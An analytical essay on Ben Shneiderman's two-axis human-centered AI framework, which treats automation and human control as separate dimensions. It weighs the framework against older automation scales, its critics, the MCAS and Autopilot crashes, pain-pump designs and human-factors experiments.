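# Ben Shneiderman's two-dimensional framework for human-centered AI: high automation with high human control

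## What was wrong with the established levels of automation?

The human-centered AI (HCAI) framework is a two-dimensional chart for designing automated systems. Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist and a pioneer in the study of how people use computers, published it in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* in March 2020. Shneiderman (2020) argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that designers have wrongly treated automation and human control as opposite ends of one line. The framework puts them on separate axes, where both can be high, and systems that combine high levels of both are more likely to be reliable, safe and trustworthy.

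Shneiderman does not formally define automation or human control, or say how to measure them. A workable reading is that automation means a machine doing all or part of a task that a person could do, and human control means a person's power to set, steer, stop or correct what a system does.

Shneiderman's first draft on arXiv, dated February 10, 2020, had the subtitle "Trusted, Reliable & Safe". Thirteen days later he changed it to "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy", because people sometimes trust systems that do not deserve it. He took much longer to give up the single line between automation and human control, which he had once used himself. Shneiderman (2021), in *Designing for Increased Autonomy & Human Control*, slides for a workshop on vehicle safety, traced this change through editions of the textbook *Designing the User Interface*. In the 1986 edition, he wrote of "balancing" automation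 and human control and drew one line between them. By the sixth edition, in 2016, the phrase was "ensuring human control while increasing automation".

### Ten levels and four stages

The levels of automation go back to Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which examined how a remote operator could work a submerged vehicle with a computer's help. The report included a scale of ten levels, from a person deciding everything to a computer deciding everything.

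Paying an electricity bill shows how the ten levels work. At Level 1 the computer gives no help. At Level 2 it lists every choice of account and payment day, at Level 3 it narrows the list to a few, and at Level 4 it suggests one. At Level 5 it makes the suggested payment if the householder approves. At Level 6 it pays tomorrow unless the householder vetoes the payment today. At Level 7 it pays and then always notifies the householder. At Level 8 it reports the payment only if the householder asks, and at Level 9 only if its own program calls for a report. At Level 10 it decides how and when to pay, and ignores the householder.

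The steps differ in who makes the decision and who is told about it. The scale leaves out many other ways a person can control the software. Two householders may both be at Level 7 even though one has set a spending cap, picked the account and kept the right to reverse any payment within a week, and the other has done none of this. The first has far more power over what the software does.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. The bill software might fetch the bills and flag an odd one unaided, let the householder choose what to do, and then send the money by itself. Its levels would be high, high, low and high, which a single scale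 can't show.

### Six levels of driving

The best-known descendant of these scales is the set of levels of driving automation that SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, issued in 2014 and has revised since. Shneiderman summarized the levels in a table that draws on the 2014 edition and an article by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. His table is much looser than the definitions in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

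| Level | Shneiderman's summary | SAE International's definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver controls steering, brakes, throttle and power | The driver performs the whole driving task, even with active safety systems |
| 1 | A specific function, such as steering or accelerating, can run automatically | The system handles either steering or speed on a sustained basis; the driver does the rest |
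| 2 | At least one assistance system is automatic; the driver has hands off the wheel and foot off the pedal | The system handles both steering and speed; the driver watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | The driver shifts safety-critical functions to the vehicle in certain conditions | The system does all the driving within set conditions; a person must be ready to take over |
| 4 | The vehicle performs all safety-critical functions in certain areas and weather | The system does all the driving within set conditions and handles its own failures, for example by pulling over |
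| 5 | Equal to a human driver in every scenario | As Level 4, but wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive |

Shneiderman's summary differs most from SAE's definitions at Level 2. He describes the driver as having physically let go of the car, but under SAE's definition the driver is still on duty, has to notice whatever the system misses, and must step in at once when needed. His summary therefore shows human involvement declining earlier than SAE's definitions do. He also calls Level 5 "full autonomy", while SAE calls it "full driving automation". SAE's 2021 edition avoids "autonomous" as misleading because even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands.

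### The charge and its precedents

Shneiderman objects that all of these scales assume a trade-off in which "increases in automation must come at the cost of lowering human control". He also thinks that all of them, even the four stages, imply that the goal is full autonomy, the top of the scale.

Bainbridge (1983) had already made part of this criticism in a much-cited paper on the "ironies" of automation. She described designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and want to remove them from the system, yet still leave them tasks such as taking over in abnormal conditions. Her criticism applies to the ambition to automate people away and does not depend on any numbered scale.

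Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), argued that levels of automation are not consistently ordered, because it is often unclear whether one action is "higher" than another. They added that levels encourage designers to think of work as a sequence when much of it happens at once, and that they offer little help to people building a system. More basically, the word "autonomy" mixes two properties, and a machine can have a lot of one and little of the other: self-sufficiency, its ability to look after itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control.

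Bradshaw and colleagues were reacting to a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. Several organizations had told the board they wanted to use levels of autonomy to guide new designs, and the board recommended that the department stop debating how to define them. The board reasoned that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that each can have its own division of work between person and computer, which can change from one moment to the next. A single number for the whole vehicle therefore gives little information about how the work is divided.

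Shneiderman quotes the board's verdict that levels had been "unproductive" as a grounding for development plans. In the longer passage, which Bradshaw and colleagues reproduce, the board is less critical of Sheridan than this quotation suggests. It says that people often interpret the taxonomy "incorrectly", as though it described whole tasks handed to a computer in steps of rising difficulty. The board was objecting to using the scale as a roadmap. That supports Shneiderman's worry about treating full autonomy as the goal more than it supports the claim about a trade-off.

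### Is the charge fair?

The accusation that full autonomy was the goal looks weak when applied to the 1978 report. Sheridan and Verplank were writing about the supervision of semiautonomous systems, and they emphasized the human operator's control. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich have pointed out that the report's table had separate columns for the human's and the computer's functions at each level, which the popular version of 2000 dropped. Shneiderman's table comes from that later version. Sheridan was uneasy too, and remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than anyone expected.

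Researchers who worked with levels of automation also did not generally treat the highest level as the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, a decision that would be unnecessary if full automation were always best. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and so preserve their situation awareness, meaning their understanding of what a system is doing and will do next.

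The desire for full automation is real, but it may have another source. Mary (Missy) Cummings, who then taught at Duke University and MIT, wrote in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014) that the predominant engineering view is to automate as much as possible, and that many control engineers see the human as a disturbance to design out. She attributed this largely to training. Her account of the levels of automation is nearly the reverse of Shneiderman's: researchers proposed them partly to show such engineers that there were options between all and nothing, and the levels provided a language for comparing designs.

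The driving levels are harder to criticize because SAE International calls them descriptive, not normative. Its account of the 2014 edition lists the same principle, so SAE did not add it later in response to critics. SAE also says that the numbers are only names, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much more difficult to build. Still, a scale numbered from 0 to 5 with "full" at the end is easy to mistake for a ranking, and few of the people who use it will have read SAE's statement that it isn't one.

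The definitions contain the trade-off, at least for the moment-to-moment work of driving, because the driver does not perform any subtask that the system performs. The driver also loses some power to take over at the higher levels. At Levels 1 to 3, the system must disengage immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, it may delay, for instance in the middle of a tight curve, and some vehicles may have no steering wheel or pedals.

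But the levels were only meant to classify what SAE calls the dynamic driving task: steering, speed, watching the road, responding to events and planning maneuvers. Deciding whether, when and where to go is outside that task at every level, and SAE treats those decisions as the user's even when software helps with the route. SAE also strongly advises against using the word "control" loosely, because saying that a driver "does not have control" might wrongly suggest the loss of all human authority. Shneiderman treats a scale of who is driving as a scale of who is in charge. The two overlap, but a Level 5 passenger who picks the destination and can ask the car to stop is still partly in charge.

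The best evidence for Shneiderman's view comes from the bottom of the SAE scale. The paper cites anti-lock brakes and collision avoidance as automation that leaves drivers in control, but does not use them to criticize the SAE levels. SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control from its levels because they act only for a moment and do not change the driver's role. When no sustained feature is engaged, a car with both is at Level 0, "No Driving Automation", the same as a car with neither. The same reasoning would exclude anti-lock brakes. With all these features, the machine does more and the driver gives up little or no control, yet the scale does not register the added automation. If human control and automation can rise together in a car, these features are the first place to look.

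The taxonomy states that the system's role and the conditions in which it can operate are independent, and that it combines them into a single set of levels for simplicity. These two dimensions are not Shneiderman's axes, but the statement shows that the people who maintain the taxonomy know a single scale leaves information out.

### Was the second dimension new?

The paper calls its framework "fresh" and "novel". But in a May 2020 New York Times article on Shneiderman's campaign, Cummings, who used his interface ideas in her design classes, said that the claim to a fresh perspective "simply is not true". She argued that the degree of collaboration between person and machine should depend on how uncertain the system is and how serious the consequences could be. Nuclear reactors, for example, are highly automated because people often cannot push the control rods in fast enough.

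Cummings had made her own chart, which plotted kinds of human behavior against uncertainty and built on a taxonomy by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. Skills, such as holding an aircraft on its heading, are the easiest to automate, provided that the sensors are reliable. Following rules and procedures comes next. Reasoning from knowledge, and the expertise that comes from having handled many failures, remain mostly human strengths. As uncertainty rises, the case for using a person gets stronger. The chart gives a designer some reason to assign a particular task to a person or a machine, which Shneiderman's axes do not do by themselves.

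Bradshaw and colleagues had also drawn two axes, and theirs are closer to Shneiderman's. The horizontal axis is self-sufficiency. The vertical axis is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, which is roughly the opposite of human control. With that axis flipped, the two charts nearly line up, and a machine with high self-sufficiency and low self-directedness would land near the corner that Shneiderman recommends, where automation and human control are both high. But Bradshaw and colleagues label that corner "under-reliance" and count it as a fault. Their example is the early Mars rovers, which a large team of NASA engineers micromanaged although the machines could have done more alone. Shneiderman's 2021 slides, by contrast, include tele-operated Mars rovers among the examples of human-centered AI.

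Self-sufficiency does not match automation exactly, because self-sufficiency is what a machine can do and automation is what it does. A rover that could steer itself but waits for instructions has high self-sufficiency and low automation. Still, Cummings was right that two-dimensional alternatives already existed. Shneiderman's narrower contribution was to make human control a separate axis and to treat the high end of both axes as the usual goal. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University and co-author of the Defense Science Board report, told the Times that she broadly agreed with the argument and, though she saw some imperfections in it, did not "know anything better".

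### Tools or teammates

Some of the critics Shneiderman cites proposed a different remedy from his. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues complained that existing approaches to human–robot cooperation all relied on levels of autonomy, both to judge machines and to divide up tasks. Their alternative, coactive design, starts with interdependence, meaning what people and machines need from each other while they work. Researchers in this line of work hope to build robots that function less like tools and more like teammates.

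Shneiderman rejects the teammate metaphor: "Computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He argues that designers who drop the metaphor will make better use of what computers have and people lack, such as advanced sensors and fast algorithms, and will be clearer about human responsibility.

The two camps largely agree about responsibility, though. Like Shneiderman, Bradshaw and colleagues hold that only people can answer for consequences and that only people decide how much authority a machine gets. The practical demands are also similar. Bradshaw and colleagues want machines whose state and next actions people can observe, understand and predict, and which respond to direction when something goes wrong. Shneiderman wants designs that are comprehensible, predictable and controllable.

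Shneiderman disagrees with Bradshaw and colleagues about what to build next. They want research into machines that can coordinate with people, because a capable colleague who cannot coordinate is a nuisance. Shneiderman sees coordination as something people do with other people, and thinks the computer's job is to reduce their workload and improve their performance. He rejects the "teammate" metaphor because he judges that it misleads designers, but he reports no experiment comparing "teammate" and "tool" designs.

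## What does the two-dimensional framework say, and where do its examples fall?

Shneiderman drew the framework as a square. The horizontal axis is automation, from low on the left to high on the right, and the vertical axis is human control, from low at the bottom to high at the top. Two lines through the middle divide the square into quadrants. He put a yellow triangle in the upper right corner and labeled it "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy". He added gray areas at the far right, for excessive automation, and at the top, for excessive human control. He placed his examples by judgment and names objective measures of automation and control as a subject for future research.

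The goal, he writes, is "often, but not always" the upper right quadrant.

### The four quadrants

The upper right quadrant, where automation and human control are both high, contains the elevator and the digital camera. An elevator passenger presses one button to call the car and another to choose a floor. The machine moves the car, opens the doors only at a floor, and coordinates with the building's other elevators according to the time of day and the number of passengers. Passengers control their destination but not the speed, and firefighters and moving crews have override controls.

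Shneiderman thinks designers most need to combine high automation with high human control for complex, poorly understood tasks in varying circumstances, because such tasks call for creative decisions. The elevator doesn't fit this description, and he in fact uses elevator shafts as an example of a setting so standardized that computers can take over more of the control. His rule is best read as identifying the tasks that require a high level of human control, though simpler machines can also give people that control.

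In the lower right quadrant, automation is high and human control is low. Airbags, pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons are there because they must act before a person could. Since nobody can step in and failure can do serious harm, Shneiderman asks for extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring in use. He also puts predictable, well-understood tasks here, such as changing gears in a car with an automatic transmission, which a driver has time to do but usually has little reason to do.

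The upper left quadrant, with high human control and low automation, is for activities that people want to master, such as riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking, and playing with children. A machine that played the piano for a student would defeat the purpose of the lessons. Software can still help people train or review their performance afterwards.

The lower left quadrant, which Shneiderman covers in one sentence, contains simple devices such as clocks, mousetraps and land mines. Land mines are a useful example because they are deadly despite their low automation. Once soldiers have buried a mine, nobody controls it, and its trigger cannot distinguish a soldier from a child.

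### Uncertainty, stakes and time

Cummings thinks uncertainty and the stakes should decide how far people and machines share a task, which is also an objection to the framework's substance. But the lower right quadrant already covers her example of reactor control rods. The New York Times article that quoted her, reprinted in the NZ Herald, lists both control rods and airbags among the exceptions Shneiderman allows. Cummings and Shneiderman also largely agree about uncertainty, since both want more human involvement as a task becomes less predictable.

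The seriousness of the outcome is harder to place on the chart. Shneiderman sorts applications by how much harm their mistakes can do. A poor film recommendation does little. Medical, legal and financial systems can do much more, but a doctor may have time to question a computer's advice or consult a colleague. After a flash crash, in which trading algorithms lose billions of dollars within minutes, market managers can often repair the damage if they have good logs of the trades. Life-critical systems such as cars and pacemakers may have to act at once, and the results may be irreversible.

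High stakes therefore do not determine the quadrant. A reactor going critical and a patient choosing a cancer treatment both involve a risk of death, but only the reactor requires a response within seconds. Cummings's example fails as a counterexample, but her complaint about the chart is partly right. Its axes leave out uncertainty, stakes and available time, which a designer has to assess before choosing a quadrant. Shneiderman discusses all three in his text, but his advice conflicts when a task is both too fast for people and poorly understood. He recommends the lower right for the first kind of task and the upper right for the second, and he gives no rule for a task that is both.

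### Too much automation

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) of Shneiderman's later book described the aim as maximum automation that still allows the highest level of supervisory control, in which a person oversees the machine. The original advice is more cautious because its gray areas represent designs that go too far along either axis.

Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System on Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing added this software to counter the plane's tendency to pitch up, and data from a single sensor could activate it, according to Insurance Journal's *House Report Slams FAA, Boeing for ‘Horrific Culmination’ of Failures* (2020). The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Crashes of Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines planes killed 346 people. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry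 faults Boeing and FAA failures* recounts how faulty readings led MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly in these crashes until the pilots could no longer recover.

Shneiderman blames overconfidence. He writes that the designers believed MCAS could not fail, so Boeing left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. Congressional investigators were harsher and accused Boeing of "concealing the very existence of MCAS" from pilots. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* has sections on a plan to downplay the system and on Boeing's rejection of an indicator light for it. On either account, the pilots lacked control largely because Boeing had not told them enough about the system they needed to override.

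Like MCAS, an airbag acts without human approval, and Shneiderman does not say exactly where acceptable computer control ends and excessive automation begins. One difference is that MCAS acted repeatedly, so a pilot who understood it might have had a chance to switch it off, whereas nobody can usefully intervene in an airbag's inflation.

His other example is the fatal crash of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, on May 7, 2016. The car was running on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when a truck crossed its path. Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic, and neither the car nor the driver braked. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip. The system detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

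Shneiderman writes that the NTSB's report cited excessive automation, and he quotes a warning from it about automation introduced "because we can". The published report includes that warning in a concurring statement by one Board member, Christopher Hart, who filed it two days after the Board adopted the report in September 2017. The Board itself did not call the automation excessive in any of its 13 findings. It gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla had warned against.

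Hart did not share Shneiderman's doubts about full automation either. He began his statement with the hope that automation could eventually replace drivers and so save tens of thousands of lives a year. But he objected to putting it on the road without enough thought about how people behave. He pointed out that few owners read the manual and that the name "Autopilot" may suggest they don't need to pay attention. Shneiderman makes the same complaint about the name.

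The NTSB's recommendations also make the crash harder to place in the framework. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use Autopilot only on highways and limited-access roads, but they could turn it on elsewhere. The Board asked manufacturers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were built for and to detect inattention more effectively. Blocking Autopilot on the wrong roads takes a choice away from the driver, which on Shneiderman's chart is a remedy for excessive human control.

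### Too much human control

Shneiderman regards deadly "human mistakes" as failures of design. His usual remedy is an interlock, a built-in block on a dangerous action. Reverse thrusters redirect a jet engine's thrust to slow the plane after landing, but using them in the air could be disastrous. So an interlock prevents pilots from engaging them until a strain gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground.

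Other interlocks keep a car from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, or keep the door of a self-cleaning oven shut above 600°F. Positive Train Control prevents train drivers from taking curves too fast. Software can similarly reject inputs or results outside a permitted range.

An interlock blocks one specific action and leaves the user in control of the rest, so the pilot still lands the plane. This works best when designers can identify the dangerous action in advance and a sensor can reliably detect when it is dangerous. A badly designed interlock can repeat the mistake of relying on one sensor. For example, a faulty gauge could prevent a pilot from using reverse thrust on a short runway. Shneiderman gives a milder example of a poor interlock, cars that lock their doors too often.

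### What "reliable, safe and trustworthy" means

The label on the yellow corner refers to how people manage and oversee the machine as well as how they design it. For Shneiderman, systems become reliable through sound technical practice, including benchmark tests, checks for biased data, and audit trails that let people study failures. According to the NZ Herald, he has argued that every robot should have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. In his view, safety comes from managers who encourage staff to report problems and who review near misses as well as accidents. Trustworthiness requires independent oversight, which can come from regulators, auditors, insurers or professional bodies.

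The 737 MAX failed in all these respects. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blamed engineers' faulty technical assumptions, management's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Shneiderman lists the FAA among the bodies whose oversight builds trust, but the 737 MAX shows that having a regulator is not enough.

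Reliability, safety and trustworthiness are also separate from the axes. Before the Boeing 737 MAX could return to service, the FAA required MCAS to receive data from two sensors, as Insurance Journal reported. A second sensor makes the automation more reliable, but it alone doesn't give the pilots more control. A pacemaker can be reliable, safe and trustworthy even though its wearer has little control over it. Shneiderman places most reliable, safe and trustworthy systems somewhere on the right side of the chart, not only in the yellow corner. A system with high automation and high human control still needs testing, management and oversight.

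### How a phone camera combines the two

To help designers reach the upper right quadrant, Shneiderman offers six "Prometheus Principles", named after the Greek god who gave fire to humanity:

- Consistent interfaces let users form, express and revise their intentions.
- A continuous display shows the objects and actions of interest.
- Actions are rapid, incremental and reversible.
- Informative feedback acknowledges each action.
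- Progress indicators show the current status.
- Completion reports confirm that the job is done.

These rules continue his earlier work on "direct manipulation", a term he coined for moving objects on a screen with a mouse or finger.

Most of the principles are easy to find in the phone camera, although Shneiderman does not match them to it one by one. The screen continuously shows the picture the user would get by pressing the button, and it updates as the user moves or zooms in. The camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands and difficult light. If it focuses on a nearby bush instead of the person behind it, a knowledgeable user can see the mistake and touch the person's face on the screen to correct it. The user can turn the flash on or off, or leave the decision to the camera. Afterwards the user can crop the picture, change its brightness or remove red eyes.

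The camera automatically adjusts many settings that the user never has to think about, and the user can override the ones that matter. The preview makes this possible by showing the effect of those settings before the photo is taken.

Progress indicators and completion reports matter less for a photograph, which takes an instant, than for an elevator ride. The elevator's display shows the current floor, and a tone and an opening door signal arrival. A well-designed thermostat also gives feedback, but its automation lasts longer. Residents see the room's temperature and the current setting, choose a new setting, and hear the heating come on or see a light. The thermostat then holds the chosen temperature without further attention.

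Mistakes with these devices are easy to correct. A photographer can take another picture and a resident can turn the heat down again, but nobody can preview an airbag's deployment. The camera is good evidence that high automation and high human control can coexist when people have time to look and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker evidence about life-critical systems, for which Shneiderman considers his goals most relevant.

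### One pain pump, four designs

Shneiderman's most detailed example is pain relief after surgery. The stakes are higher here because patients often need morphine or a similar drug, and an overdose can stop their breathing. He sketches a design for each quadrant.

| Quadrant | Device | How the patient gets the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Lower left | Simple drip bag | The bag delivers a fixed amount regularly |
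| Lower right | Automatic pump | The machine chooses doses using the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| Upper left | Patient-controlled pump | The patient squeezes a trigger; an interlock typically blocks another dose for 6–10 minutes and limits the total over 1–4 hours |
| Upper right | Patient-controlled pump with sensors and machine learning | The patient squeezes a trigger; the machine chooses a suitable dose and prevents overdosing |

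In the upper-right design, patients can also find out how the pump works and why it limits their medication. A hospital control center monitors hundreds of pumps, handles power cuts and other failures, and collects data to improve the next generation.

The example makes a good case for combining high automation with high human control, because the patient and the machine have different information. Sensors do not measure how much pain a person feels, and a person in pain is a poor judge of how much more morphine is safe. But the patient may have less control with the more advanced pump, in the upper right, than with the simpler one, in the upper left. A squeeze outside the lockout period delivers a known dose from the simpler pump but is closer to a request on the advanced one. The control center also gives hospital staff more power, and the chart does not separate their control from the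 patient's.

Several groups have built and tried pumps with parts of the upper right design. The closest is a Singaporean pump that Sng, Tan and colleagues (2020) describe in *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia*. They tested it between January and June 2017, before Shneiderman published his framework. Patients pressed a button for 1 milligram of morphine. The lockout began at seven minutes, and the pump adjusted it based on how often the patient asked and on heart rate and blood oxygen readings. An abnormal reading paused the pump, and a critically abnormal one stopped it until a doctor or nurse had reviewed the patient and restarted it.

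The trial had 19 patients, all women recovering from gynecological surgery. The pump paused for 14 of them and made an emergency stop for 10. All 19 were satisfied, and none had a clinically significant breathing problem. There was no comparison group, so the trial cannot show that the pump was safer than an ordinary one. Sng and colleagues acknowledged that interference with the sensors could cause false alerts. During a false alert, a patient in pain may press the button and get no dose, so poor automation reduces the patient's control.

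This pump varied the time between doses but not their size, and it had no machine learning or control center. A follow-up trial of an improved version will not show whether it is safer either. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Vital Signs-Integrated Patient-Assisted Intravenous Opioid Analgesia for Post Surgical Pain* describes a plan for 150 women but lists an enrollment of 40, again with no comparison group. The expected completion date has moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, according to DataLookout's page of the same title.

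An epidural pump in the trial *Comparison of Postoperative Pain and Adverse Effects* gives the patient's button a larger role, because requests for pain relief also adjust the automated background flow. Each successful press delivers a dose and raises the continuous flow by 0.5 milliliters an hour. After two hours without a dose, the pump lowers the flow by 0.3 milliliters an hour. It always keeps the flow between fixed limits.

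Chinese hospitals have used something like the control center on a much larger scale. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Analgesia quality index improves the quality of postoperative pain management*, studied 14,747 patients whose pumps sent data to a central monitoring station. In 2018 the hospital began using machine learning to score the quality of pain management and included the scores in staff appraisals. The share of patients with moderate to severe pain fell from 26.3% to 21.7%, with no significant difference in total adverse reactions. Both groups had networked pumps, so the comparison tests the scoring rather than the control center. Other changes in care over the seven years of the study may also have contributed.

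A small randomized trial tested the network more directly. After surgery for colorectal cancer, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligent patient-controlled intravenous analgesia improves the outcomes of older patients*, gave networked pumps to 30 patients and ordinary pumps to another 30. If a patient pressed the button three times without effect during the 10-minute lockout, the system alerted an anesthesiologist, who could give extra medication and adjust the pump. A day after surgery, the median pain score during movement was 2 out of 10 with the networked pumps and 5 with the ordinary ones. The staff who recorded the scores knew which pump each patient had, which could have influenced the results. Although the title calls the pump "artificial intelligent", the anesthesiologists changed the doses, and the automation alerted them sooner to patients who needed help.

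## Can automation rise without human control falling?

Shneiderman's claim that automation and human control can both be high can be read in three ways. The weakest reading is that more automation does not by definition mean less control. A stronger one is that good design can often raise both. The strongest is that high levels of both make people perform better and more safely.

Automation and human control are not opposed by definition if control means power over what the system does. A phone camera allows both, because it focuses automatically and lets users override the focus. If control instead means the share of the work that a person does, as in SAE's driving levels, automating any subtask reduces it.

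Shneiderman's examples of the camera, the elevator and the thermostat don't show how often good design can raise both automation and human control, because he picked them as successes and concedes that "many real-world designs are flawed". He even expects some systems to move toward less human control, since proven designs can in time run with less supervision. He predicts that his approach will "dramatically increase human performance" but reports no measurements of it.

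### Where do anti-lock brakes go?

Shneiderman's examples show why the chart needs the objective measures he leaves to future research. He puts anti-lock brakes in the lower right quadrant, with airbags and pacemakers, but later in the paper he lists them among products that combine high human control with high automation, because they help drivers keep traction on difficult roads. Automatic transmissions also appear in both places.

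Anti-lock brakes can reasonably be rated either low or high on human control. The driver has no say in how the system releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second, so someone rating only the brakes would put human control low. But a car with locked wheels doesn't respond to steering. The system keeps the wheels turning so the driver can still steer around an obstacle, and someone rating the whole car would say that it increased the driver's control. A designer can't tell from the chart whether to rate the brakes or the car.

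Surgical robots are also hard to place, but on the automation axis. Shneiderman cites them as automation that gives people finer control, since surgeons can make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach. Angelique Taylor, who designs hospital robots, associates the da Vinci surgical robot with high human control and low automation in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (2022), her review of his later book in Issues in Science and Technology. They agree that the surgeon has a lot of control but differ over how much automation is involved. The robot automates few decisions, because the surgeon decides on every cut, but it does a good deal of work between the surgeon's hand and the blade, such as scaling down movements.

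Airlines have also had difficulty ranking cockpit automation by level. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) cites a Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had built their policies around a simple hierarchy of levels. Several abandoned the hierarchy because pilots use the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that have no natural order.

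### Goals, means and the power to stop

"Human control" can mean choosing the goal, choosing the means of reaching it, or being able to stop and override the machine along the way. Shneiderman's account of home appliances doesn't distinguish between these. He writes that users pick the settings they want and then "turn control over to sensors and timers", but a few lines later he writes that the same machines give them "better control". Both statements are true because users choose the goal but give up most control over the means.

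| Device | Goal | Means | Stopping or overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | Passenger picks a floor | Machine sets the speed and coordinates the cars | Firefighters and movers have override controls |
| Dishwasher | User picks a program | Sensors and timers run it | User can stop it to add a plate |
| Phone camera | User picks the picture | Camera adjusts focus and light; user can change both | User can retake or edit the picture |
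| Anti-lock brakes | Driver decides to brake | Computer varies the pressure | Driver can release the pedal |
| Driverless taxi | Passenger picks a destination | Car steers, brakes and sets its speed | Passenger can ask the car to stop |

An ordinary elevator passenger controls little besides which floor to go to. If that is enough for the upper right quadrant, a passenger who gives a driverless taxi an address belongs there too, and arguably has more control, with far more destinations to choose from. Yet Shneiderman rated the self-driving cars of 2020 as having inadequate human control. The surroundings in which elevators and cars operate explain the different ratings better than the controls they give passengers. Almost nothing happens in an elevator shaft that would make a passenger want to steer, whereas a car meets snow, construction zones and police officers directing traffic.

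This suggests that Shneiderman is often judging whether people have enough control for the situation rather than how much they have. He credits the elevator with "appropriate human control" and uses "appropriate control" again in his conclusion. Appropriate control is a sensible goal, but it makes the claim harder to test. If designers can call the control in any successful system appropriate, success and appropriate control will always go together. To test the claim, someone has to say in advance how much control a task needs.

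### What happens when the automation fails?

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured the effects of automation for decades. Many rank systems by "degree of automation" (DOA), which rises when a machine does more within one of the four stages of a task or takes on a later stage. They often expect a higher degree of automation to improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

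In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarized the result as support for the trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance after the automation failed got worse (−0.34), as did situation awareness (−0.29).

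The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation for analyzing information with automation that also helped choose an action. The correlations were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, but only two of the six experiments measured the latter.

These results challenge Shneiderman's framework but don't refute it. The experiments used a scale on which the machine generally gains decisions as the person loses them, so the results mostly show what happens under the one-dimensional model he rejects. The meta-analysis did not compare highly automated systems that gave people more control with ones that gave them less. Still, the loss of situation awareness is a problem for any design that relies on an override. A pilot who has a working off switch but doesn't understand what the plane is doing has only nominal control. Shneiderman's remedy is informative feedback.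 The group checked whether the way a system displayed its automation made a difference and found no sign that it did, but they had too few experiments to rule it out.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect carries over to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments included participants who weren't students, and the two researchers saw little evidence of a trade-off in those four. Air traffic controllers showed no effect of automation on any of the six measures. In the experiment with airline pilots, automation had a strong benefit in routine work, but there were no data on the other five measures.

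Jamieson and Skraaning then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance during failures.

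Wickens and colleagues replied that this was no proper test:

- The failure was a valve that would not close, so the plant failed while the software that supported the crew kept working.
- The test of situation awareness asked operators which readings mattered, and not what the readings were at that moment.
- The operators' own ratings of being "out of the loop" went in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts.
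- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a loss.
- It had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures.

The objection about the valve is the most serious, because the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself. A tool that helps people deal with other faults may well help more when it does more. That is also why the experiment matters for Shneiderman. With more automation, trained crews seemed to know what to watch at least as well as with less, as long as the automation worked. Wickens and colleagues accept that the 2014 analysis included few experiments with real operators, and they consider it an open question how far the effect applies to complex workplaces.

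### Automatic, with an undo button

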